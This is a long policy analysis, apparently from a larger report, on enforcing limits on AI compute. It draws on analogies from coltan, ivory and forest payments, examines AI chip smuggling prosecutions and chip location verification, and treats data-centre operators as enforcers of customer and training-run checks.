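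The coffee rules limited this in two ways. London controlled the supply of stamps, and it could compare the copies it received from producing countries with importers' reports. Trade statistics allow a rougher version of the second check. In 2024, other countries reported importing more coltan from Rwanda than Rwanda reported exporting, which suggests that some left the country unrecorded. But this comparison can't detect Congolese ore with a Rwandan tag, because both sets of figures count it as Rwandan.

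### The dispute over legal ivory

If officials will certify illegal goods for money, banning all trade may be safer than allowing certified trade. Elizabeth Bennett of the Wildlife Conservation Society made this argument about ivory in *Legal ivory trade in a corrupt world* (2015). International trade had been illegal since 1989, apart from a few approved sales of stockpiles, but several countries still allowed shops to sell old or approved ivory. A dealer who bribed an official could pass off a poached tusk as legal ivory.

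According to Pacific Standard's *Ending the Sale of All Ivory May Be the Only Way*, Bennett accepts that a small, tightly controlled luxury market might help elephants in theory, but honest officials would have to control every step from the raw tusk to the finished bangle. WCS's *Peer-reviewed paper says any legal trade in ivory will contribute to elephant's* reports her evidence that they won't. Six of the eight countries most implicated in ivory trafficking rank in the more corrupt half of the world, and so many countries with elephants rank badly that she doubts reform could come in time. She concludes that governments should close every ivory market.

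Smith, Biggs and colleagues (2015) replied in *Elephant conservation and corruption beyond the ivory trade* that corruption undermines bans too. Poachers can bribe rangers and smugglers can bribe customs officers whether or not selling ivory is legal. Smith and colleagues found no evidence that legal trade is more vulnerable to corruption than other approaches, and they think ordinary measures such as audits and open hiring can reduce corruption. Legal sales can also pay for protection. National Geographic (2014) cites a figure of more than $15 million raised for elephant conservation and local communities by the sale of 102 tonnes of stockpiled ivory.

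Smith and colleagues are right that a ban leaves rangers and customs officers as bribable as before, but it does remove one opportunity for corruption. Where all ivory is illegal, a police officer who finds a carving in a shop window doesn't need to know where the tusk came from, and the shopkeeper has no document to pass it off as legal. The seller has to bribe, or hide from, every officer who might see the ivory.

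The effect on elephants is harder to establish. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar estimated in 2016 that the announcement of a large legal sale in 2008 had increased poaching by about two thirds, but other researchers analysed the same carcass counts and disagreed.

This choice would arise in an AI treaty that licensed some large training runs and banned others. A ban on all runs above a size threshold would be easier to police than a licensing system, but it would stop runs that members considered safe.

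### Suspending trade with a whole country

Buyers can also stop trading with a country until its government deals with the problem. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, members can recommend suspending all trade with a state in the species the treaty covers. Thailand faced this threat in 2014 because its law let people sell ivory from domesticated Thai elephants, and dealers used the law to pass off African tusks as Thai ivory. A suspension would have hit Thailand's exporters of orchids and reptile skins, who had nothing to do with ivory.

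Thailand passed an ivory law in January 2015 that required owners and traders to register their ivory. The wildlife trade monitor TRAFFIC had counted more than 14,000 ivory items on sale in Bangkok in early 2014, but fewer than 300 by mid-2016. Some sellers may have moved online or out of the city, but a drop of that size suggests the government had been able to police the market all along.

Thailand stood to lose much more from the suspension than it could gain from ivory. Rwanda has more at stake in coltan, its second-largest export earner after gold. Global Witness wants governments to make aid to Rwanda conditional on an end to its support for M23. Several donors suspended aid over that support in 2012, and M23 collapsed the next year. A UN brigade with orders to fight the rebels had also arrived by then, so it isn't clear how much the aid suspensions contributed.

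A suspension hurts honest exporters along with guilty ones. ITSCI objects to a boycott of Rwandan coltan for this reason, since some of it does come from Rwandan mines. But the harm also gives honest exporters a reason to press their government to act, which can help if the government listens to them.

### Norway's payments for standing forest

Norway has tried rewarding governments instead. In 2008 it promised Brazil up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation in the Amazon, and by 2019 it had paid about $1.2 billion into the Amazon Fund, which Brazil's development bank manages. The size of each year's result came from a simple calculation:

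result = (average past clearing − this year's clearing) × carbon dioxide per hectare

The fund valued each tonne of carbon dioxide at $5. It assumed that a hectare held 100 tonnes of carbon, equivalent to 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so each hectare saved was worth about $1,835. In 2010 people cleared about 7,000 square kilometres, compared with a past average of 19,500. At the fund's price, that reduction was worth about $2.3 billion, far more than Norway had promised for the whole period. A little more clearing would not have reduced Norway's payment, so the scheme gave Brazil almost no reason to save one more hectare.

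Brazil's space research institute measured the clearing from satellite images. The host state was therefore measuring its own performance, but it published the maps, and foreign scientists could check them against other satellite images.

Norway's payments probably did not cause the decline. Clearing had already fallen by more than half between 2004 and 2008, before Norway paid anything, and the research on satellite alerts credits Brazil's own enforcement. The payments may have strengthened the officials who wanted that enforcement to continue, but they did not restrain President Bolsonaro, who opposed it. When his government dissolved the fund's committees in 2019, Norway stopped paying, and clearing kept rising for two more years. Norway resumed payments after the change of government in 2023.

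Indonesia received a similar promise of up to $1 billion in 2010, and the next year it stopped issuing new licenses to log or plant oil palm in primary forest and on peatland. Ben Groom, Charles Palmer and Lorenzo Sileci (2022) compared protected forest with similar forest outside the moratorium. They found that by 2018 the protected dryland forest had kept at most 0.65 per cent more of its cover, and they found no effect on peat forest. At $5 a tonne, the carbon saved was worth between $339 million and $435 million.

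Norway was slow to pay for these results. Indonesia cancelled the agreement in 2021, complaining that no money had arrived, and received its first payment, $56 million, under a new agreement in 2022. The ministry of forestry had measured the reduction, and outside experts had reviewed it. The modest result is unsurprising because a payment to Jakarta gives a local official who makes money from logging no reason to stop unless ministers share it with him or punish him.

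The best evidence for payments comes from Guyana, which Norway promised up to $250 million. Anand Roopsind and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that the country lost 35 per cent less tree cover in 2010–15 than it would have without the programme. Losses rose after the payment period ended.

### Policing or covering up

A government that stands to lose money over a breach can stop the breach or hide it. Let V be the payment or trade at stake, and d the chance that outsiders discover a cover-up. Let C be how much more it costs to police the limit than to hide the breaches, and G what the government itself earns from them. Policing is the better choice if

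d × V > C + G

Suppose a government would lose a payment of $100 million a year if outsiders caught it falsifying its production figures. Policing its officials would cost $30 million and falsifying the figures $5 million, so C, the extra cost of policing, is $25 million. If the government earns nothing from the breaches, it will prefer policing once outsiders have more than a 25 per cent chance of catching the falsification. Doubling the payment lowers that threshold to 12.5 per cent. But if the government earns $200 million from the breaches, a $100 million payment won't persuade it to police its officials, even if outsiders are certain to catch the falsification.

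These incentives therefore suit a government whose officials have betrayed it. They give it a reason to spend on backchecks and better pay, and it knows far more than a foreign donor about which officers to watch. They can also influence a government that tolerated a breach without profiting much from it, as Thailand's did.

If buyers drop a supplier whenever its government prosecutes a corrupt inspector, the government will prosecute fewer inspectors. ITSCI fairly complains that critics treat its incident reports as proof of failure. By that standard, a scheme that reported nothing would look better. Donors can avoid discouraging enforcement by paying for measured results, such as the area of forest left standing, and not penalising governments for the offenders they catch.

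This works only if the government can't influence the measurement. In 2019 David Gaveau, a French scientist working in Indonesia, helped estimate that fires had burned far more land that year than the government reported. Indonesia deported him in early 2020, officially over his visa.

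## Smuggled AI chips and the officials who check them

Since 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are the closest existing test of a limit on compute, because enforcing them requires tracking valuable chips in countries the United States doesn't govern. Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale, and nobody has yet shown that they had to bribe foreign officials to do so.

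The controls are a poor match for a treaty in some respects. They limit trade but not use, so a company in Malaysia may run as many chips as it can buy. The United States wrote them and can change them alone. In January 2026 it approved some sales to China of the H200, a chip it had previously barred, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. China never accepted the limit, and the transit states, which chips pass through on the way to China, never promised to enforce one like it. A Thai official who watched a server leave Bangkok for Shanghai was therefore not breaking any commitment Thailand had made. The controls can't show how host states would treat a limit they had signed, but they do show how much sellers, auditors and a few travelling inspectors can achieve when host states have made no such commitment.

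### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the charges. Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. They allege that the servers went through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

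Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's summary gives a figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least $510 million, but news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, held up shipments and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the conspirators then filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and presented them to the company's auditors as the real servers. In December 2025, the conspirators allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for an inspector from the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded two men working on them.

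The auditing was also compromised, if the indictment is right. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. KION reports that during one audit, Sun took pictures of the staged servers for an auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. This is ordinary collusion, except that the inspector worked for the seller rather than a government.

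Super Micro, the seller, also had a reason not to look closely at Company-1, which became one of its 15 largest buyers, according to Fortune (2026). Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive, since reporting a violation meant losing a client. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three men deceived it.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives his sentencing date as September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang is a fugitive. The claims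 about Liaw and Chang are still allegations.

### Other prosecutions

Another Californian, Greg Lui, was arrested on 1 October 2026 after an FBI investigation. He is accused of sending more than $300 million in servers to China, and an FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) said the buyer was the Chinese government. Lui allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies forward them.

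Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that the group allegedly exported 74 servers to China and staged a fake data-centre audit. Authorities seized another 56 servers at the border.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of chips. A US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu's company had almost no assets, and more than $50 million in transfers linked to China funded the scheme.

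| Case | Amount involved | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (Super Micro) | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1, at least $510 million of it specified as diverted | Sun convicted on his own plea, Liaw awaiting trial, Chang a fugitive |
| Hsu | $160 million | Convicted on his own plea |
| Lui | Over $300 million | Charged |
| Nine defendants in Taiwan | 130 servers, 56 of them seized | Charged |

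### Where the Thai buyer would have put the servers

Prosecutors haven't named Company-1. Bloomberg identified it in May 2026 as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and reported that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba told Reuters it had no dealings with OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. OBON's chief executive also denied any part in smuggling, according to Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*.

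US officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had nowhere to run what it bought. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from October 2026, says OBON needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space. A purchase order in the Lui case allows a rough check. It priced 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys almost 9,000 servers. A standard server holds eight chips, so OBON would have had about 71,000 chips. Since 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, 71,000 would need about 71 megawatts, and newer chips draw more.

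A little-known company would have needed more than a quarter of Thailand's working data-centre capacity, which was about 350 megawatts in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit*.

Nvidia replied that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation" is an opportunity for America. It said a company can borrow against its servers to pay for the space to house them. This is possible, since Thailand approved more than 2,000 megawatts of new data centres in 2025. But chips lose value quickly, so a firm that leaves $2.5 billion worth of them in a warehouse while it looks for a building is either very badly run or not planning to use them.

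The false leases suggest that somebody at Super Micro asked about capacity and accepted a document as proof. A satellite image would have been harder to fake, since even a site with a fifth of the space OBON needed would be visible.

### How many chips got through

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary enormously.

- Bloomberg found that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. A plan is not a delivery, but US officials now believe that smugglers have brought in at least that many, according to Engadget.
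- Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024. Their central figure was 140,000. They combined several incomplete kinds of evidence, including press reports about individual smugglers.
- Epoch AI puts the total up to the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, as reported in The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026).

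These figures cover different periods and don't necessarily conflict. Epoch AI's range is the most useful for judging enforcement because it covers the longest period. Assuming about $35,000 a chip, the price in Lui's purchase order, the Super Micro, Lui and Hsu cases together involve about 84,000 chips, even if everything Company-1 bought went to China. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's lowest figure, so most smuggled chips have probably not led to any public charge.

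Nvidia argues that Chinese buyers don't need its smuggled hardware because Huawei's chips have improved, but that is hard to reconcile with sales on this scale. Nvidia also says smuggled servers get no official support or updates, which lowers their value, but evidently not enough to deter buyers.

Bloomberg found financing documents in which two companies in China listed racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One rack, which held 72 chips and weighed about a tonne and a half, was of a type that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called too big to smuggle. Reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. Gigabyte wouldn't say who had bought it. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell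 Chips* (2026) notes that it also isn't clear whether the United States had authorised the shipments.

One of the lenders was a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. If the racks were smuggled, a public body was financing contraband and the borrower was putting it on record. Neither had much reason to hide this, since the US had imposed the restriction and China had never agreed to it.

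Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says finished models also contain evidence of which chips trained them. Developers start training a model by filling it with random numbers, and DePue says the pattern of those numbers depends on the type of chip and partly survives training. He reports finding the Blackwell pattern in the newest models of four Chinese companies. If he is right, outsiders could learn which type of chip trained a published model without an inspection. They still wouldn't know where the chips were, because a Chinese company can rent chips in another country.

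### No bribed officials so far

None of these prosecutions has publicly accused a transit state's official of taking a bribe or helping the smugglers. The closest is an email described in the Lui indictment. Soon after the 27 servers left for Kuala Lumpur, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official that all of them had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If the email is genuine, an official was told about the shipment, but that is far from evidence that he was paid or helped.

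Smugglers had little reason to bribe officials abroad, because in most of these countries they needed neither the officials' permission nor their silence. The United States didn't require a license to ship such servers to Malaysia or Singapore, and Thailand has no chip controls of its own. Even in Taiwan, breaking US chip controls isn't itself a crime, so prosecutors there had to use other charges, including breach of trust. US prosecutors may still have missed bribes abroad or chosen not to mention them.

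Those charges show that a transit state can act without a matching law if it wants to. Singapore is investigating whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that in November 2026 Singapore's home affairs ministry complained of only limited cooperation from Super Micro, the American seller, which disputes this.

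The smugglers mainly had to deceive the seller's staff and, occasionally, an American inspector. The Commerce Department posts *export control officers* abroad to carry out *end-use checks*, which are visits to see whether a buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. It had about a dozen such officers worldwide in 2025, and CNAS found that only one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The number may have grown since. The officers also check every other kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

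More officers would help, but only if they test the machines as well as count them. If half the servers in a warehouse are replicas, an inspector who counts boxes will find the right number, while one who picks five servers at random and switches them on has a 97 per cent chance of finding a fake. If nearly all are replicas, testing one or two is enough. A warehouse may not have the power or network connections for such a test, in which case the inspector would need to bring equipment or take a few machines away.

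Paying auditors more would not have been a realistic alternative. If Chinese buyers paid just 10 per cent above the official price, the servers diverted in those few weeks of 2025 brought in an extra $51 million. Under the formula for bribe-proof pay, an auditor with a one in ten chance of getting caught would be certain to refuse any share of that money only if his job were worth $510 million to him.

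### Chips that prove where they are

A chip that could prove its own location would make replicas useless. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds there and back comes from a chip no more than

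100 × t kilometres

away. If a chip answers a computer in Bangkok within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 2,900 kilometres from Bangkok, so a chip there would need at least 29 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying its key.

The check can't identify who is using a chip or what it is computing, and it can't distinguish a smuggled chip from one that is switched off. OBON could have said that its servers were still in their boxes, waiting for a building. The rule would therefore need to set a deadline for connecting chips after purchase and require a visit to any buyer whose chips had not connected by then.

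The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced chips to build in some form of location verification and report chips that turn up in the wrong place. Such a requirement was still only a proposal after the Super Micro arrests, and Jacobs reported then in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that industry leaders doubted it would fully stop the trade. In October 2026, Engadget described support in Congress for tighter export rules as tepid.

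Nvidia's main public objection is about security. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that hidden controls in chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The hacking concern is a good argument against a switch that can disable a chip remotely, but a weaker one against a signed reply to a timing test, which gives the outside computer no control over the chip. Nvidia has itself built software that lets customers check where their chips are, though it does little against smuggling because it is optional and smugglers won't install it. Reber's concern about trust is more serious, because Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia over possible tracking features, and some buyers may prefer a rival's chips that lack them.

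Location checks would also miss many chips already sold. A register of owners would be a cheaper way to start tracking those. Investigators could have used one to look up the buyer of the rack in Shanghai, if each resale had been recorded honestly.

### Rewards for informants

A scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro has many potential informants, because it needs people to build, move and label thousands of replicas and to repack the real servers. Another case began in early 2024, when someone anonymously emailed the Commerce Department screenshots of messages about a plan to buy servers and send them on to China, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Prosecutors later charged three people with trying to smuggle millions of dollars' worth of chips through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens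 Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their reports bring in. Congress is lukewarm about both this bill and the location bill.

Informants who are promised a share of the fine earn a lot only if the offender can pay. There was almost nothing to collect from Hsu's shell company, so an employee who reported it might have received very little. A fine of $100 million on a large manufacturer would earn an informant at least $10 million. The bill would therefore mostly reward tips about big, solvent companies. That may be a reasonable focus, because smugglers can replace a shell company within weeks but would struggle to replace a supplier of thousands of servers. For cases like Hsu's, the government could pay informants a fixed sum or a share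 of the value of the chips it seizes.

Many of the people who handle smuggled servers live in Southeast Asia. They would need to know about the reward and trust an American agency to protect them from employers it has little power over.

### Permits in transit states

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country, and companies must give 30 days' notice. Mondaq's guide for investors describes Malaysia's controls as a burden on top of the American ones and notes that Thailand has none. The payments that prosecutors describe in the Lui case date from 2024, before the Malaysian rule, so the case can't show whether permits work.

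The permit gives Malaysian officials a legal reason to stop a shipment, but they could also take bribes to issue one. If the 27 servers in the Lui case were worth 20 per cent more in China, a permit to send them on would be worth up to $1.5 million to the smuggler. Enforcing the limit could therefore introduce bribery over chip shipments in Malaysia, so a rise in corruption cases there would not mean that the permits had failed.

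Smugglers can also avoid Malaysia. They need only one country that lets the chips through, just as Indonesian loggers needed only one district head. Thailand is the obvious choice because it lacks controls. Permits would work better if all the likely transit states required them and told the named destination country what to expect. If Singapore customs had been told to expect 27 servers, for example, it could report that none had arrived.

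Sellers can refuse to supply a suspicious buyer without waiting for a government, but this has also had mixed results. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed went on to import $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, as reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's chips reach customers through many server makers, so a refusal works only if all of them follow it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that it diverted chips to the Shanghai site. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in late November 2026.

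That same week, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop all server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Insiders described "sheer chaos in the region", according to Freedom Bunker. Like a CITES trade suspension, the halt gives the four governments a reason to adopt their own controls, if Nvidia and Washington tell them what would be enough to restart shipments.

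## Data-centre operators as enforcers

A Chinese company that can't buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one in another country. This requires no smuggling, so an inspector who visits the data centre will find every server where it should be. The data-centre operator is better placed to notice such use, because it knows who pays for the chips and how heavily they are used.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that operators help enforce AI rules much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. Two of them had suggested the first step, customer checks, in 2023, as had Microsoft. A bank must identify its customers, keep records, report suspicious payments and sometimes freeze an account. An operator would identify anyone who rents enough chips to train a large model, record how much they use, report training runs above a set size, and turn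 away or cut off customers who lack approval. Few companies rent computing on that scale, so the checks would affect far fewer customers than banking rules do.

### What an operator can see

Operators don't normally look at their customers' code or data, but they collect a lot of other information to send bills and keep the machines running. The table is based on work by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed staff at large and small operators.

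| Information | Does the operator have it? | What it shows | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Use a front company |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most computing the customer can have done | Split the work between operators |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the chips are training one model together | Change the pattern of work, at some cost in speed |
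| How busy each chip is | Sometimes | The same, more precisely | The same |
| Code, training data, the model itself | No | What the customer is building | Not applicable |

An operator can sometimes tell from a customer's bill alone that the customer stayed under the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations. Even at peak speed, 300 H100s can't exceed 7.8 × 10²³ operations in a 30-day month. A customer with 1,000 chips could have exceeded the limit, so the operator would need to look more closely.

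Large training runs are recognisable because thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchanging data with one another in regular bursts but sending little to the outside world. In one study, software used readings of this kind to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers' work is more varied, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high.

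Suppose an operator runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which ten break the limit, and its software misclassifies 5 per cent of the jobs that break the limit and 5 per cent of those that don't. It will flag about 59 jobs, and fewer than ten of them will be real breaches. A flag alone is therefore a poor reason to cut off a customer, though it does justify asking them questions.

Splitting a run is harder to detect. A developer could rent 300 chips for a month from each of four operators in turn, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. At normal efficiency the whole run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, but each operator's records would show only a quarter of that, which is under the limit. The operators could detect the full run only by pooling their records, and the developer could choose operators in countries that don't share such records with each other.

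### From customer checks to export law

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make American operators identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later.

The current requirement comes from export law. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or about twenty other places. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced this requirement, which took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the threshold equals 758 H100s.

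An operator that starts serving such a customer after the chips arrive needs a license too. Operators already serving one have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Sellers must obtain the operator's customer checks, including checks on who owns each customer. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

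The rule restricts who rents chips and was never meant to cap training. A Chinese customer with 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could pass 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. As National Law Review points out, the rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports.

The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not fully survive a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for the power to regulate it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed a bill to grant that power by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

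The rule also puts pressure on host states. The bureau says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, whoever the customer is. These countries include the main transit points in the smuggling cases. Companies based in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

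### Chips that Chinese companies rented

The clearest documented case was probably legal at the time. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules*, published in November 2025, traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. Aivres, a Californian server maker, sold them to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million, and INF Tech of Shanghai signed a contract to use them. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had broken US law.

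The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already barred supplying a data centre when a Chinese company was to use more than half of its computing power. If INF Tech was the main user in Jakarta, the deal may have needed a license after all, though few companies knew of this reading. The chips also amount to about seven times the new threshold, so Indosat would need a license to keep serving INF Tech beyond February.

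CBS News' November 2026 investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, looked at sellers and operators with Chinese owners. One was Aivres, which was called Inspur until the United States blacklisted several companies in its Chinese parent group in 2023. The blacklist did not cover the American subsidiary, so Nvidia could legally keep supplying it. Aivres then exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in under two years. Its chips went to two companies in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, which provided computing to the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance. Two senators proposed in August that the bureau review whether American affiliates can buy what their blacklisted parents can't, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

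The second company, RiCloud AI of San Jose, belongs to a firm based in Shenzhen. RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer that had earned $609,000 the year before. RiCloud's parent and the whisky importer have had the same chairman. An operator would have to check ownership and management to find this connection, because the names and addresses would show only an American company leasing to a Taiwanese one. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

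Megaspeed is the only operator here under criminal investigation. It began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. American agents and Singapore police have inspected its sites, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Sending the chips to China without a license would have been illegal, but renting them to Chinese customers was widely thought to be legal until November 2026. Inspectors can count the chips to check whether any were sent away, but they need the operator's customer records to check who rented them.

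Network traffic would be an unreliable way to identify foreign customers. The Wall Street Journal found that Chinese companies renting chips abroad sometimes carried their data there on hard drives in suitcases.

### When refusing a customer pays

Data-centre operators depend for revenue on the customers they would be asked to police. Indosat, for instance, bought its servers only after INF Tech had agreed to be the client, so refusing INF Tech would have meant giving up the whole project.

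In an example with invented numbers, an operator has 300 servers to rent for two years. A prohibited customer would bring a profit of $30 million, and the best lawful customer would bring $20 million. The fine for serving the prohibited customer is $50 million, and the government catches one such contract in ten. The expected fine is therefore $5 million, so the operator earns $25 million on average by accepting the prohibited customer and $20 million by choosing the lawful one.

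A data-centre company has the same two problems as a host state: its staff can be bribed, and its owners can be complicit. Suppose a compliance officer who earns $150,000 a year has to approve a customer. Even if the owners want to obey the law, the customer can bribe him to lie. If getting caught would cost him two years' pay and the chance is again one in ten, lying costs him $30,000 on average, and a customer with tens of millions at stake can easily offer more. If the owners want the contract, he has a reason to stay quiet even without a bribe, because he would lose his salary by reporting them.

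| Change | Average profit from the prohibited customer | Better choice for the owners |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | Accept |
| Double the officer's salary | Slightly under $25 million | Accept |
| Double the fine | $20 million | No difference |
| Double the chance of detection | $20 million | No difference |
| Double both | $10 million | Refuse |
| Bar offenders from buying new chips, which would cost this operator $200 million | $5 million | Refuse |
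| Pay the officer 10 per cent of the fine for reporting | $5 million | Refuse |

The reward raises the chance of detection. If half of all reports lead to a fine, the officer can expect $2.5 million for reporting and loses $300,000 in pay. He therefore reports, and the chance of a fine rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The owners could try to buy his silence for $2.2 million, but the prohibited contract is worth only $5 million more than the lawful one, so they could afford to silence two people at that price but not three.

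Raising a fine has no effect on an operator that couldn't have paid the smaller one. Losing access to chips hurts even a company with no savings, if it wants to stay in business and has no other supplier. Under the November rule, operators that miss the 90-day deadline face restrictions on future chip supplies.

None of these changes is large enough when the operator trains the model itself. If a banned run were worth $1 billion to the company, a fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it, even with a 50 per cent chance of detection. Google builds AI models and owns the data centres where they are trained, and OpenAI and Anthropic have close financial ties to companies that supply their computing. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such arrangements. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for operators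 and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves.

The host state may also own an operator, in which case fines have little effect. Private ownership is only a partial protection. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to assist the state, and in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A government with such powers could probably also make an operator keep quiet about a training run.

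### Who audits the operator

Under the November rule, chip sellers are the first to audit data-centre operators, but they also want to make the sale. The presumption against operators that won't answer gives sellers a reason to ask questions. It is less effective against operators that lie, because a convincing list of lawful customers lets the seller go ahead. At Super Micro, false leases allegedly served that purpose.

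Nvidia has added its own condition, telling customers that it would not sell to operators that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 5,000 of them to Chinese customers and still meet that condition, though 5,000 is more than six times the number that triggers the license requirement. Nvidia has also said it will make some foreign operators use its location-tracking software, which had been optional, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

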